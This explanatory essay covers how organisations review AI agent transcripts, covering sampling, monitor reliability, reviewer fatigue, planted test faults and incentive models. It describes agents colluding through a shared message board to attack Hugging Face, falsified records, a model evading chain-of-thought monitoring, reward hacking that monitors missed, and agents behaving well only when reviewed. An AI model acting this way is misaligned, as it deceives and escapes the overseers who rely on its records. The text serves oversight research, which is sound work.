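Keyword searches confirmed the refusals and found warnings about usage policy in 31% of another model's transcripts. For patterns with no fixed wording, the researchers had a language model check individual messages for a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Three models made such statements in 20% to 60% of their messages on unsolved tasks. Checking messages one at a time was more reliable than checking whole transcripts.

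The language model was the expensive part. Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 transcripts at that rate would cost about £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would be lower because failed attempts were the longest. Counting messages costs almost nothing and was enough to reveal the worst problem.

This order of work suits common faults. When 30% of a model's runs share a fault, someone who reads ten runs has a 97% chance of seeing it. But someone who reads a small sample first would almost never see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and so wouldn't know to search for it. The UK AI Security Institute lists other limits. It had no fixed procedure for the manual reading, ran the language-model scans on only some transcripts, and spot-checked the results without measuring their error rate.

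### More analysis than people could read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much harder case, the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated by posting over 70,000 messages and files in a shared software store. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

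The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, which is more than all the time the company has set aside for review.

#### How the transcripts were chosen

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check how much this selection left out, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. OpenAI and the investigators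 both concluded that the selected transcripts held a minority of the activity, roughly 30% by OpenAI's estimate.

OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied every run of the test between July 7 and July 13 whose text contained the message board's address. The investigators already had some of these 1,196 transcripts. When they repeated their check on the combined set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more, leaving one unexplained. With one miss in 100, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of messages traced is about 95%, close to METR's estimate that agents in the dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The recorded actions account for a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

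After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. The wider set included transcripts from nearly all the agents that had written messages, so the investigators could follow those messages to the agents that read them and work out how the large joint projects had developed.

This check is useful beyond one incident because it measures missed cases without anyone reading the unselected transcripts. The company could draw 100 random entries from its database's log and see whether it has a transcript that accounts for each. The check can't find activity that left no record in the source being sampled. The investigators drew their messages from the main board, so agents that communicated only through other channels would not have counted as missing. Scans of the transcripts suggested that those channels carried a small share of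 the communication.

#### What the investigators left to AI agents

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. People read the passages these agents picked out, along with many messages and a few random extracts.

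Even with threshold triage on this scale, the investigators still had too much to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. Another layer to summarize the findings might have helped, but people would then have relied on AI judgement at one more step.

That judgement was often poor, and METR calls the agents "often-unreliable". One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing agent's write-up did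 not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewing agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

Some sweeps found faults that others had missed. A sweep for unauthorized communication missed a channel that a sweep for deleted messages found. A sweep for deception missed false entries in some transcripts, and the investigators later found at least 96 cases with a sweep designed to detect them. Nobody knows how many faults all twelve sweeps missed.

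Some of the findings are firmer than others. The investigators could examine the board's messages directly, and the check on random messages supports the claim that they had most of the transcripts. Claims that something rarely or never happened are weaker, because they depend on sweeps that had already missed things. METR accepts that its scans for attempts to deceive people could have missed clearer examples, especially if there were only a few. It also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it.

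METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without the agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also set the dates, agreed on the questions the investigators would answer, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

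### Reliance on recorded reasoning

All of the OpenAI monitoring described above relies heavily on agents' recorded reasoning, often called the chain of thought. An agent's actions may be ambiguous, but it sometimes states its goal outright in its reasoning. These monitors work only while the reasoning remains informative and readable, so OpenAI tries to avoid training models directly on how their reasoning looks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitorability as a property of both the monitor and the agent. Monitoring can therefore become less effective, even with a better monitor, if the agents become harder to read.

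OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to do this, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's other evaluations.

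Both changes affect how to interpret the monitor's output. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would produce that result, but so would reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI's other evaluations make better behaviour a plausible explanation, but the number of flags is not enough to distinguish between the two.

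Models may continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that they will as they grow more capable, based on two indirect measures that the researchers call imperfect. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and the second is how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better basic training and some design changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise the second.

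A company might not notice the decline. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, a monitor whose catch rate falls from 95% to 60% still flags about 101 of them, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Reviewers would have just as much to read, and most months would look the same. The company therefore has to retest the monitor on runs it knows are faulty whenever it changes its agents.

The company can also run that test twice, once with the recorded reasoning and once with only the actions and their results. If the monitor catches 19 of 20 faulty runs with the reasoning and 11 without it, much of its performance depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. The company would then have good reason to invest in checks that don't need the reasoning, such as comparisons with records that the agent can't change or, if the company has access to the model's internal activity, activation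 probes.

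## The reviewer's time and attention

People still have to read the transcripts a selector picks, however well it ranks them. In most of the calculations so far, we assumed that every review took 24 minutes and every verdict was correct. But some transcripts take far longer to review than others, and reviewers get tired, overlook rare faults and accept an AI's opinion without checking it.

### Reviews of unequal length

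*Counsel* reports review times of about 20 minutes per transcript for customer-service agents and 30 for agents that wrote data-analysis code. An ordinary review would probably take longer. The three annotators each had over ten years' experience in data science, and they read only transcripts in which an AI judge had flagged at least one step. Their task was to decide whether each flag was right, which is less work than searching a whole transcript for errors. *Counsel* also cites other researchers' figure of about two hours per transcript for the SWE-bench programming tasks.

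The company's 24 minutes per transcript are therefore plausible when a monitor has marked the suspicious steps, but may be too few for a random audit. If each audit review took two hours, 40 hours would cover only 20 transcripts, and finding no faults in them would put the upper limit on the fault rate at 13.9% instead of about 3%.

When reviews take different amounts of time, choosing transcripts becomes a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Let $v_i$ be the value of reviewing transcript $i$ and $x_i$ a choice of 1 (review it) or 0 (skip it), with $c_i$ again the minutes it takes. If the values of separate reviews add up, the company's problem becomes

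$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le 2400,\quad x_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

A natural rule is to rank transcripts by value per minute, $v_i/c_i$. The values below are invented.

| Kind of run | Minutes | Value | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 20 | 2 | 0.100 |
| Data analysis | 30 | 2.7 | 0.090 |
| Programming | 120 | 9 | 0.075 |

Ranking by value alone would put the programming runs first, and 20 of them would use the whole budget for a total value of 180. Ranking by value per minute would put the customer-service runs first, and 120 of them would fit in the same budget for a total value of 240.

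The rule can fail near the end of the budget. Suppose 130 minutes remain, with one customer-service run and one programming run left. A reviewer following the rule reads the customer-service run first, which leaves 110 minutes, too few for the programming run. The company gets a value of 2, when reviewing the programming run instead would have given it 9.

The rule falls short of the best choice by less than the value of the first transcript that doesn't fit. This is because, if the company could read part of that transcript and get a proportional part of its value, filling the budget this way would be at least as good as any choice of whole transcripts. In the example, the loss is less than 9 out of about 240. If even this matters, a computer can find the exact answer by considering each transcript in turn and working out the best total for each number of minutes from 0 to 2,400, which takes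 about 24 million simple steps.

Errors in the estimated values and times will usually matter more than the choice between these two methods. Ranking by value per minute also favours short runs, so if the selector undervalues long runs, reviewers may never read one and discover the error. A random audit should give every run some chance of selection, however long it is. For estimating a fault rate, the best review probability was proportional to the model's expected error. By the same argument, it is now proportional to that error divided by $\sqrt{c_i}$, so a run that takes four times as long to read as another with the same expected error gets half the chance of review.

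### What fatigue might do

Reviewers may become less reliable as they work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studies this using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A guard, which combines an AI model with fixed rules, scores each action's risk and either allows the action or sends it to a person for approval.

Turan chose mostly hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions and 23 disguised or hostile ones, and labelled them all himself. He considered 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. A language model then labelled the same actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement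 $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed about 71% of the time. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

No people took part, so the kappa measures how much one model's labels changed across three sets of instructions, not how much human reviewers disagree about risk. The annotators for *Counsel* reached 0.78 on a similar scale, but they judged specific flagged errors, and only 15 transcripts went to all three.

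Turan's main result comes from a simulation. After $\ell$ reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr).$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. As the guard sends more actions for approval, safety rises at first because the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through without review, then falls because the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive.

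| Reviews before fatigue ($C$) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan measured the guard's scores and the personas' labels, but assumed the fatigue curve. He says that the fall in safety follows from that assumption and is not a finding about real people. The curve has no recovery, so a break would not help the simulated reviewer. Under the same assumptions, an attacker could hide a malicious action behind routine ones. With $C=25$ and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

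The result also depends on the order of the reviews, because extra reviews do harm in this model only when they come before a dangerous action. The company has a finished log, so it can put the most suspicious transcripts first, and later reviews cannot make the earlier ones worse. Its reviews also take 24 minutes each and are spread over several days, while an approval may take seconds. As a precaution, the company should give reviewers the most important transcripts when the reviewers are fresh. Random-audit transcripts should fall at random times of day, because always reviewing them last, when reviewers are tired, could make the log look cleaner than it is.

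There are reasons to expect real reviewers' performance to decline somewhat. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that the decline can last longer than a working day, because people who leave a task to automation lose the skill they need to check it. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of automation and AI, so it supports the direction of Turan's curve but not its shape. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them work that keeps their skills up.

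### Why people miss rare faults

Even a rested reviewer may miss rare faults. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched simulated luggage images for tools. The searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

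A simple model shows that part of this effect needs no loss of attention. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of a transcript is a number that averages 0 for sound runs and $d$ for faulty ones, with a normal spread of 1 in each group. If a share $p$ of runs are faulty, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a fault only when the suspicion exceeds

$$\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

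With $d=2$, a reviewer who aims to be right as often as possible uses a cutoff of 1 when half the runs are faulty, and misses 16% of faults. When 10% are faulty, the cutoff rises to 2.1 and the reviewer misses 54%. At 1%, it is 3.3 and the reviewer misses 90%. The reviewer can tell faulty runs from sound ones equally well in all three cases. But being right as often as possible is the wrong goal when a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cutoff at 1% returns to 1. The company should therefore ask reviewers to report weak suspicions and have a second person check them.

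*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes the same difficulty for people who audit AI systems. An auditor may see a stream that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure. The institute asks for research on remedies but gives no measurements. The luggage experiment is only indirect evidence for agent transcripts, because a person can search an image in seconds but needs many minutes to read and reason about a transcript.

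Selection already helps a little by making faults less rare in what reviewers read. In the earlier example where the monitor flagged 8 of the 10 faulty runs, 1.6% of the 500 flagged transcripts are faulty, compared with 0.1% of the whole log. Faults are rarest in random audits, so reviewers may miss a larger proportion of them there than in flagged transcripts, which would bias the estimated fault rate downwards. The company can reduce this difference by mixing audit transcripts with flagged ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

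#### Planting known faults

A more direct remedy is to plant transcripts with known faults among the real ones. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If 10 of the company's 100 reviews are planted cases, reviewers have more reason to stay alert, and the company gets a rough idea of how many faults they miss.

Those 10 reviews take four of the 40 hours and provide no information about the log. To find more real faults in the remaining 36 hours than they would have found in 40, reviewers have to raise the share they catch by more than one ninth, for example from 70% to 78%. It is unknown whether planting faults has that much effect on people who read transcripts.

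Ten cases also give only a rough measure of the catch rate. If reviewers find 8 of the 10, the exact 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The company could plant 10 each month and combine the results, as long as its reviewers and agents do not change much.

Someone also has to make the planted cases, and reviewers may learn to recognize artificial ones. Old transcripts with confirmed faults are more realistic, but reviewers may remember them. The company has to tell the reviewer that a case was planted before anyone resets a password or warns a customer in response, and keep planted cases out of its fault count. Planted cases cover only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of, as do the simulated attacks used to test monitors.

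### When agreeing is easier than checking

Reviewers may also decide that careful reading isn't worth the effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people who check answers suggested by an AI. The AI is wrong with probability $p$. A person who puts in effort $e$ catches an AI error with probability $q(e)$ and otherwise accepts the suggestion, so the final answer is right with probability

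$$1-p\,(1-q(e)).$$

Suppose $q(e)=e$ and effort costs the person $e^2/2$. If the employer pays $R$ for each correct answer, extra effort earns $Rpe$ on average, and the person does best by choosing $e=Rp$. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Almost all of this money pays for answers that the AI got right.

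Checking a random sample of the answers does not prevent this incentive collapse, because the AI is usually right on those too. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on observed accuracy has to grow without limit as the AI's errors disappear. The proof covers bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers, although it guarantees a much slower increase for these schemes than in the example.

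They propose that the employer plant wrong suggestions, which they call sentinel tasks. Each task is a sentinel with probability $\rho$, and the person earns a bonus $b$ for correcting the planted suggestion. The best effort in the example is $e=\rho b$, whatever the AI's accuracy. If 10% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 5, the effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per task.

The scheme works only if people can't spot the sentinels without doing the checking it is meant to encourage. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct AI answers or reusing real AI errors that people have already corrected. Real errors look more natural, but the employer needs a stock of them.

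They tested the scheme on an opinion survey and a set of protein data, combined with a method that chooses which cases to label. The combination matched the precision of the alternatives with about 80% less budget on the survey and 70% less on the protein data. But they simulated the labellers' effort with the formulas in the example. Real reviewers may care about their reputation or want to do the job well, and the employer would not know their effort curves in advance.

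The company has the same problem even if it pays fixed salaries. When 99% of a monitor's flags are false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread is right 99% of the time. In a random audit, where the monitor cleared most of the runs, a reviewer who simply agrees with the monitor is also usually right. Judging reviewers by accuracy would reward both habits. The company should judge them on planted cases in which the easy answer is wrong. Some of these should be sound runs that look suspicious, because otherwise reviewers could do well by calling everything faulty. The company could also hide the monitor's opinion until a reviewer has given a first verdict, but the reviewer would then have to search the whole transcript without the monitor's help.

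### What helps people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work with the standard display, which listed each step with text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two. Many participants found the display long and repetitive, and several had doubts about a step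 but decided not to check it.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart made the process most prominent. But each design was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. Participants also took longest with the specification, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others.

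In the third study, the researchers compared the standard display with a specification linked to the full record. Twelve new participants used each version to judge four answers, two right and two wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

| Result | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
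| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95% interval includes zero, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for firm conclusions. The rise in false confidence was the largest effect, though its interval only just excludes zero. False confidence may have risen because the display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

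The participants were checking answers to everyday questions rather than looking for serious misconduct, so the numbers may not apply to the company's reviewers. But those reviewers probably face the same danger, which is that a display that makes reviews faster can also make them more confident in wrong verdicts. The company would not notice this if it measured only speed and satisfaction.

### Choosing what part of a transcript to show

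A selector therefore has to decide how much of each transcript to show reviewers and how to present it. In the knapsack problem, each transcript then has several versions, such as the full record or a few excerpts, which differ in review time and value. The company picks at most one version of each transcript.

Suppose 250 transcripts each have a 10% chance of a serious fault. A full review takes 24 minutes and catches 80% of the faults, while a six-minute review of excerpts catches 50%. One hundred full reviews would take 40 hours and find 8 faults on average. Reviewing excerpts from 200 transcripts and the other 50 in full would take the same time and find 14. But if reviewers catch only 20% of faults from excerpts, the mixed approach would also find 8, and the company would have recorded an "acceptable" verdict on many more faulty runs. The company should test the excerpts on transcripts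 with known faults before relying on them, and record with each verdict what the reviewer saw.

The choice of excerpts matters because the fault may be something the agent failed to do. Participants in the three studies wanted to see what the agent had looked for and not found, and which other sources it could have used. Reviewers would miss this if they saw only the steps that support the agent's final answer. The excerpts should also include the agent's assumptions and any evidence against its account, and reviewers should be able to open the full record. In random audits, reviewers should read the full record so that the estimated fault rate doesn't depend on which excerpts a model selected.

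### When to look during a long run

The timing of reviews also matters if a person can still correct the agent's work. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) ask when someone with a fixed number of check-ins should use them. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that later check-ins take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the best schedule has gaps between check-ins that stay the same or grow as the work goes on.

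The proof swaps two gaps. Suppose the first two check-ins come after stages 5 and 7, so the gaps are five stages and two stages. Moving the first check-in to stage 2 reverses the gaps. The total drift stays the same, because it depends only on the lengths of the gaps, but the person now reads two stages of work at the first check-in instead of five. If reading took no time, nearly equal gaps would be best.

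Luo and Ding tested schedules of three check-ins over ten stages on two tasks, with language models playing the agent, the person and the judge. On 40 sections of academic writing, check-ins at stages 1, 4 and 9 scored 5.06 out of 10, and roughly even spacing (stages 2, 5 and 8) scored 5.01. On 10 web pages, stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 and even spacing scored 7.56. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors, and on the web pages stages 1, 4 and 9 did worse than even spacing, at 7.04. Having any check-ins made a much larger difference, since without them the writing scored 3.93 and the web pages 4.36. Early check-ins mainly saved reading. If reading time is proportional to the number of stages completed, the best web-page schedule took about a third less of it than even spacing.

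The principle does not help the company choose transcripts from its finished log, because a review can no longer steer the agent. It could help with a run that lasts for days, if the main risk is that the agent has misunderstood the task. It is a poor guide to when an agent might do something dangerous. A coding agent may write harmless code for nine stages and get permission to change the live database only in the tenth, so the company should require a check before that step, however many check-ins it has already used.

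## Agents and selectors with a stake in what is shown

A company that sells an AI agent may also supply the tool that picks transcripts for review, and it earns more if the customer approves the agent. The agent may also have a stake if training rewarded it for runs that reviewers liked. A selector with a stake can leave out unfavorable transcripts even if every transcript it shows is genuine. An agent with a stake may behave well only where it expects a review, or it may change what reviewers can see. These problems need different remedies. Even an assistant that shares all the overseer's goals may sometimes hide things from the overseer.

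### Honest reports that help the wrong side

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can sway a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what evidence to gather. In their example, a prosecutor decides what investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge, who knows why he chose it. The numbers in their example also fit a supplier that wants an overseer to approve its agent. The overseer starts 30% confident that the agent is sound and approves it only if her confidence reaches 50%.

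Without evidence she never approves, and with a perfect test she would approve 30% of the time. The supplier does best with a test that passes every sound agent and 3/7 of the unsound ones. This test passes 60% of agents ($0.3+0.7\times3/7$), and half of those are sound, so a pass raises her confidence that an agent is sound to exactly 50%, and she approves. She approves 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of agents are sound and that the supplier designed the test to win approvals.

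The rules of probability allow this because they require only that her confidence after the test equals, on average, her confidence before it ($0.6\times50\%+0.4\times0\%=30\%$). If she starts at confidence $p$ and approves at a higher level $t$, no test can lead her to approve more than $p/t$ of the time. With a threshold of 90%, the supplier could get approval at most 33% of the time, provided it believed she would stick to that threshold.

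Although every report is true, the test does not improve her decisions. She is right 70% of the time with it, and would be right just as often if she rejected every agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's best test generally works this way. The listener is certain she is right when she makes the choice the sender likes least, but when she is still unsure, she has only just enough evidence to justify her choice.

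Reviewing too few transcripts can have the same effect as a badly designed test. Suppose an unsound agent commits a serious fault in 5% of its runs, and reviewers never miss a fault in a transcript they read. Suppose also that the overseer approves an agent only if every randomly chosen transcript is clean and she is at least 50% confident that the agent is sound.

| Random reviews | Unsound agents that pass | Confidence after a pass | Chance of approval |
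|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 17 | 42% | 51% | 59% |
| 50 | 8% | 85% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% | 30% |

Seventeen reviews are almost ideal for the supplier, but 100 would serve the overseer nearly as well as a perfect test. She should therefore set the number of reviews herself rather than accept a plan just because its results will be reported honestly.

The model assumes that the overseer knows exactly how the test works. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a listener who has to infer the sender's rule from past cases. It finds that in the prosecutor's example, the listener does better with a limited number of past cases than with an unlimited number. This is probably because a listener with few cases may distrust a rule that only just justifies approval, so the sender has to give her better evidence.

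An economist who applied the model to AI, in a post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, doubted that anyone could define the possible states of the world in most real cases, though it might be feasible for a particular question. Whether an agent is sound looks like such a question, but the overseer can't work out how often unsound agents would pass a test without some idea of what might be wrong with them.

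### When silence counts as bad news

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can withhold what he knows and found that buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose that agents have safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that suppliers can prove their scores at no cost. If no supplier disclosed a score, an overseer would assume the average of 3, so suppliers with a 4 or 5 would do better to disclose. The average among the remaining suppliers would then be 2, so those with a 3 would disclose as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, so those with a 2 would also disclose. Only suppliers with a 1 would have nothing to gain from disclosing, so the overseer can treat silence as proof of the lowest score.

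The argument fails if evidence might be missing for an innocent reason. Suppose 10% of runs are faulty and a supplier withholds the records of all of them. If the logging system also accidentally loses 5% of the records of fault-free runs, 69% of the missing records are from faulty runs. If it loses half of the records of fault-free runs, that share falls to 18%, and the overseer can conclude much less from a missing record. Reliable logging therefore makes deliberate omissions easier to recognize. The argument also fails if suppliers can forge evidence, if disclosure is expensive, or if the overseer doesn't think about what is missing.

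A supplier can hand over all 10,000 transcripts in a log and still control what the overseer sees by recommending 100 of them. She cannot treat its silence about the other 9,900 as suspicious, because she had no time to read them. If the supplier picks 100 clean transcripts, she learns only that at least 100 are clean, so up to 99% of the log could be faulty. If a random audit turned up 100 clean transcripts instead, the upper limit on the faulty share would be near 3%.

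She can make much of Milgrom's argument apply again by asking to draw the 100 transcripts herself. An honest supplier would lose almost nothing by agreeing, so a refusal would be informative in a way that a biased recommendation is not.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to AI. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether overseers could get more information from a misaligned AI by limiting the form its messages take. It also notes that, unlike in most economic models, developers can change an AI's goals in response to what it does. An AI that recognizes it is in training might therefore have an incentive to avoid revealing anything that would lead to such a change.

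### What it takes to deter an agent

A random audit may discourage faults as well as find them. Suppose an agent gains $g$ from a fault and loses $L$ if a reviewer reads that run, which happens with probability $p$. The fault doesn't pay if

$$g-pL\le 0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p\ge\frac{g}{L}.$$

If reviewers read 100 transcripts chosen at random from 10,000, $p$ is 1%, so the loss has to be at least 100 times the gain. If they catch only 80% of the faults they read, the loss has to be at least 125 times the gain.

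Spreading the reviews evenly can leave them with no deterrent effect. If the loss from being caught is 50 times the gain from a fault, a 1% chance of review is too low to deter an agent. Putting all 100 reviews into the half of the log where faults would do most harm raises the chance there to 2%, which is just enough. But the company would then have no deterrent in the other half and no estimate of the fault rate there.

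The condition was made for someone who knows the odds, dislikes the penalty and can't tell which runs reviewers will read. An AI model may not fit this description. But the condition can still work in training without the model calculating anything, because training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward on average. It will therefore tend to discourage a fault when $pL$ exceeds $g$. If a fault gains 1 point ($g$), a reviewed fault is penalised 200 points ($L$) and reviewers read 1% of runs ($p$), the fault loses 1 point on average.

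The signal may still be very weak. If the agent commits the fault in one run in 1,000, training will penalize the fault only about once in 100,000 runs. When a company reviews an agent already in use, a bad verdict has no effect on that agent unless someone uses the verdict to retrain or replace it. Whether the prospect of retraining influences the agent's behaviour depends on its earlier training.

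#### Agents that can tell which runs have labels

The averaging no longer works if the agent can tell reviewed runs from the others. With the same numbers, the fault loses the agent 199 points in every reviewed run and gains it 1 in every other run. Training can then produce an agent that behaves well only in runs that look reviewed, and a larger penalty won't help because it never applies to the other runs.

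*Gradient Routing* (2024) demonstrated this with a small simulated agent. The agent moved around a grid with two target squares, one the researchers wanted it to reach and one they wanted it to avoid. The reward distinguished between the squares in only a random share of cases, and the agent's input showed which cases those were. In the rest, either square earned the full reward.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the wrong square when the reward could penalize going there, and to head for it when the square was nearby and the reward could not penalize the move. Training only on the labelled cases didn't solve the problem, because agents trained that way failed to learn the task.

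The researchers had more success when they used the labels to control which part of the network learned from each case. They trained one part on labelled cases that ended at the right square and another on those that ended at the wrong square, then ran the agent using only the first part. With labels on 5% of cases, the agent did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

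The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to behave differently inside a known gap in supervision. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because in such a simple grid ordinary training does almost as well if it stops before the agent learns to exploit the unlabelled cases. The researchers call the setting narrow and note that their method needs an agent that still behaves coherently when only one part of the agent is in use.

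*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could earn full reward by cheating. A monitor caught one kind of cheating and always missed the others. When the researchers penalized what the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating that way but cheated in another way in about 26% of its attempts. Someone who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

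The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed were never penalized, so even a very large penalty could not have deterred them. Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and used the monitor's flags to decide which parts of the model would learn from each attempt. After they removed the part that had learned from the flagged attempts, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The tasks were artificial and the researchers designed the monitors to have a particular blind spot, so the method needs testing on monitors whose blind spots are unknown.

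The company's easiest precaution is to choose transcripts for the random audit only after the runs have finished, so that nothing during a run can reveal the choice. It should also keep some verdicts out of training. If it trains an agent on everything its monitor flags, flags could drop because the agent has improved or because its faults now occur where the monitor doesn't check. The company can distinguish between the two only through reviews that cover the whole log.

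### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide something

An agent that changes what people can observe doesn't necessarily have goals that conflict with the overseer's, although the falsified records in METR and Redwood's 2026 investigation are an obvious reason to distrust such an agent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an AI assistant who receive exactly the same reward. Only the person knows her preferences, and each may be able to see things that the other can't.

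They say that an assistant interferes with observations when it could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world but gave the person strictly more information. One observation gives strictly more information than another if she could reproduce the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise, but not the other way round.

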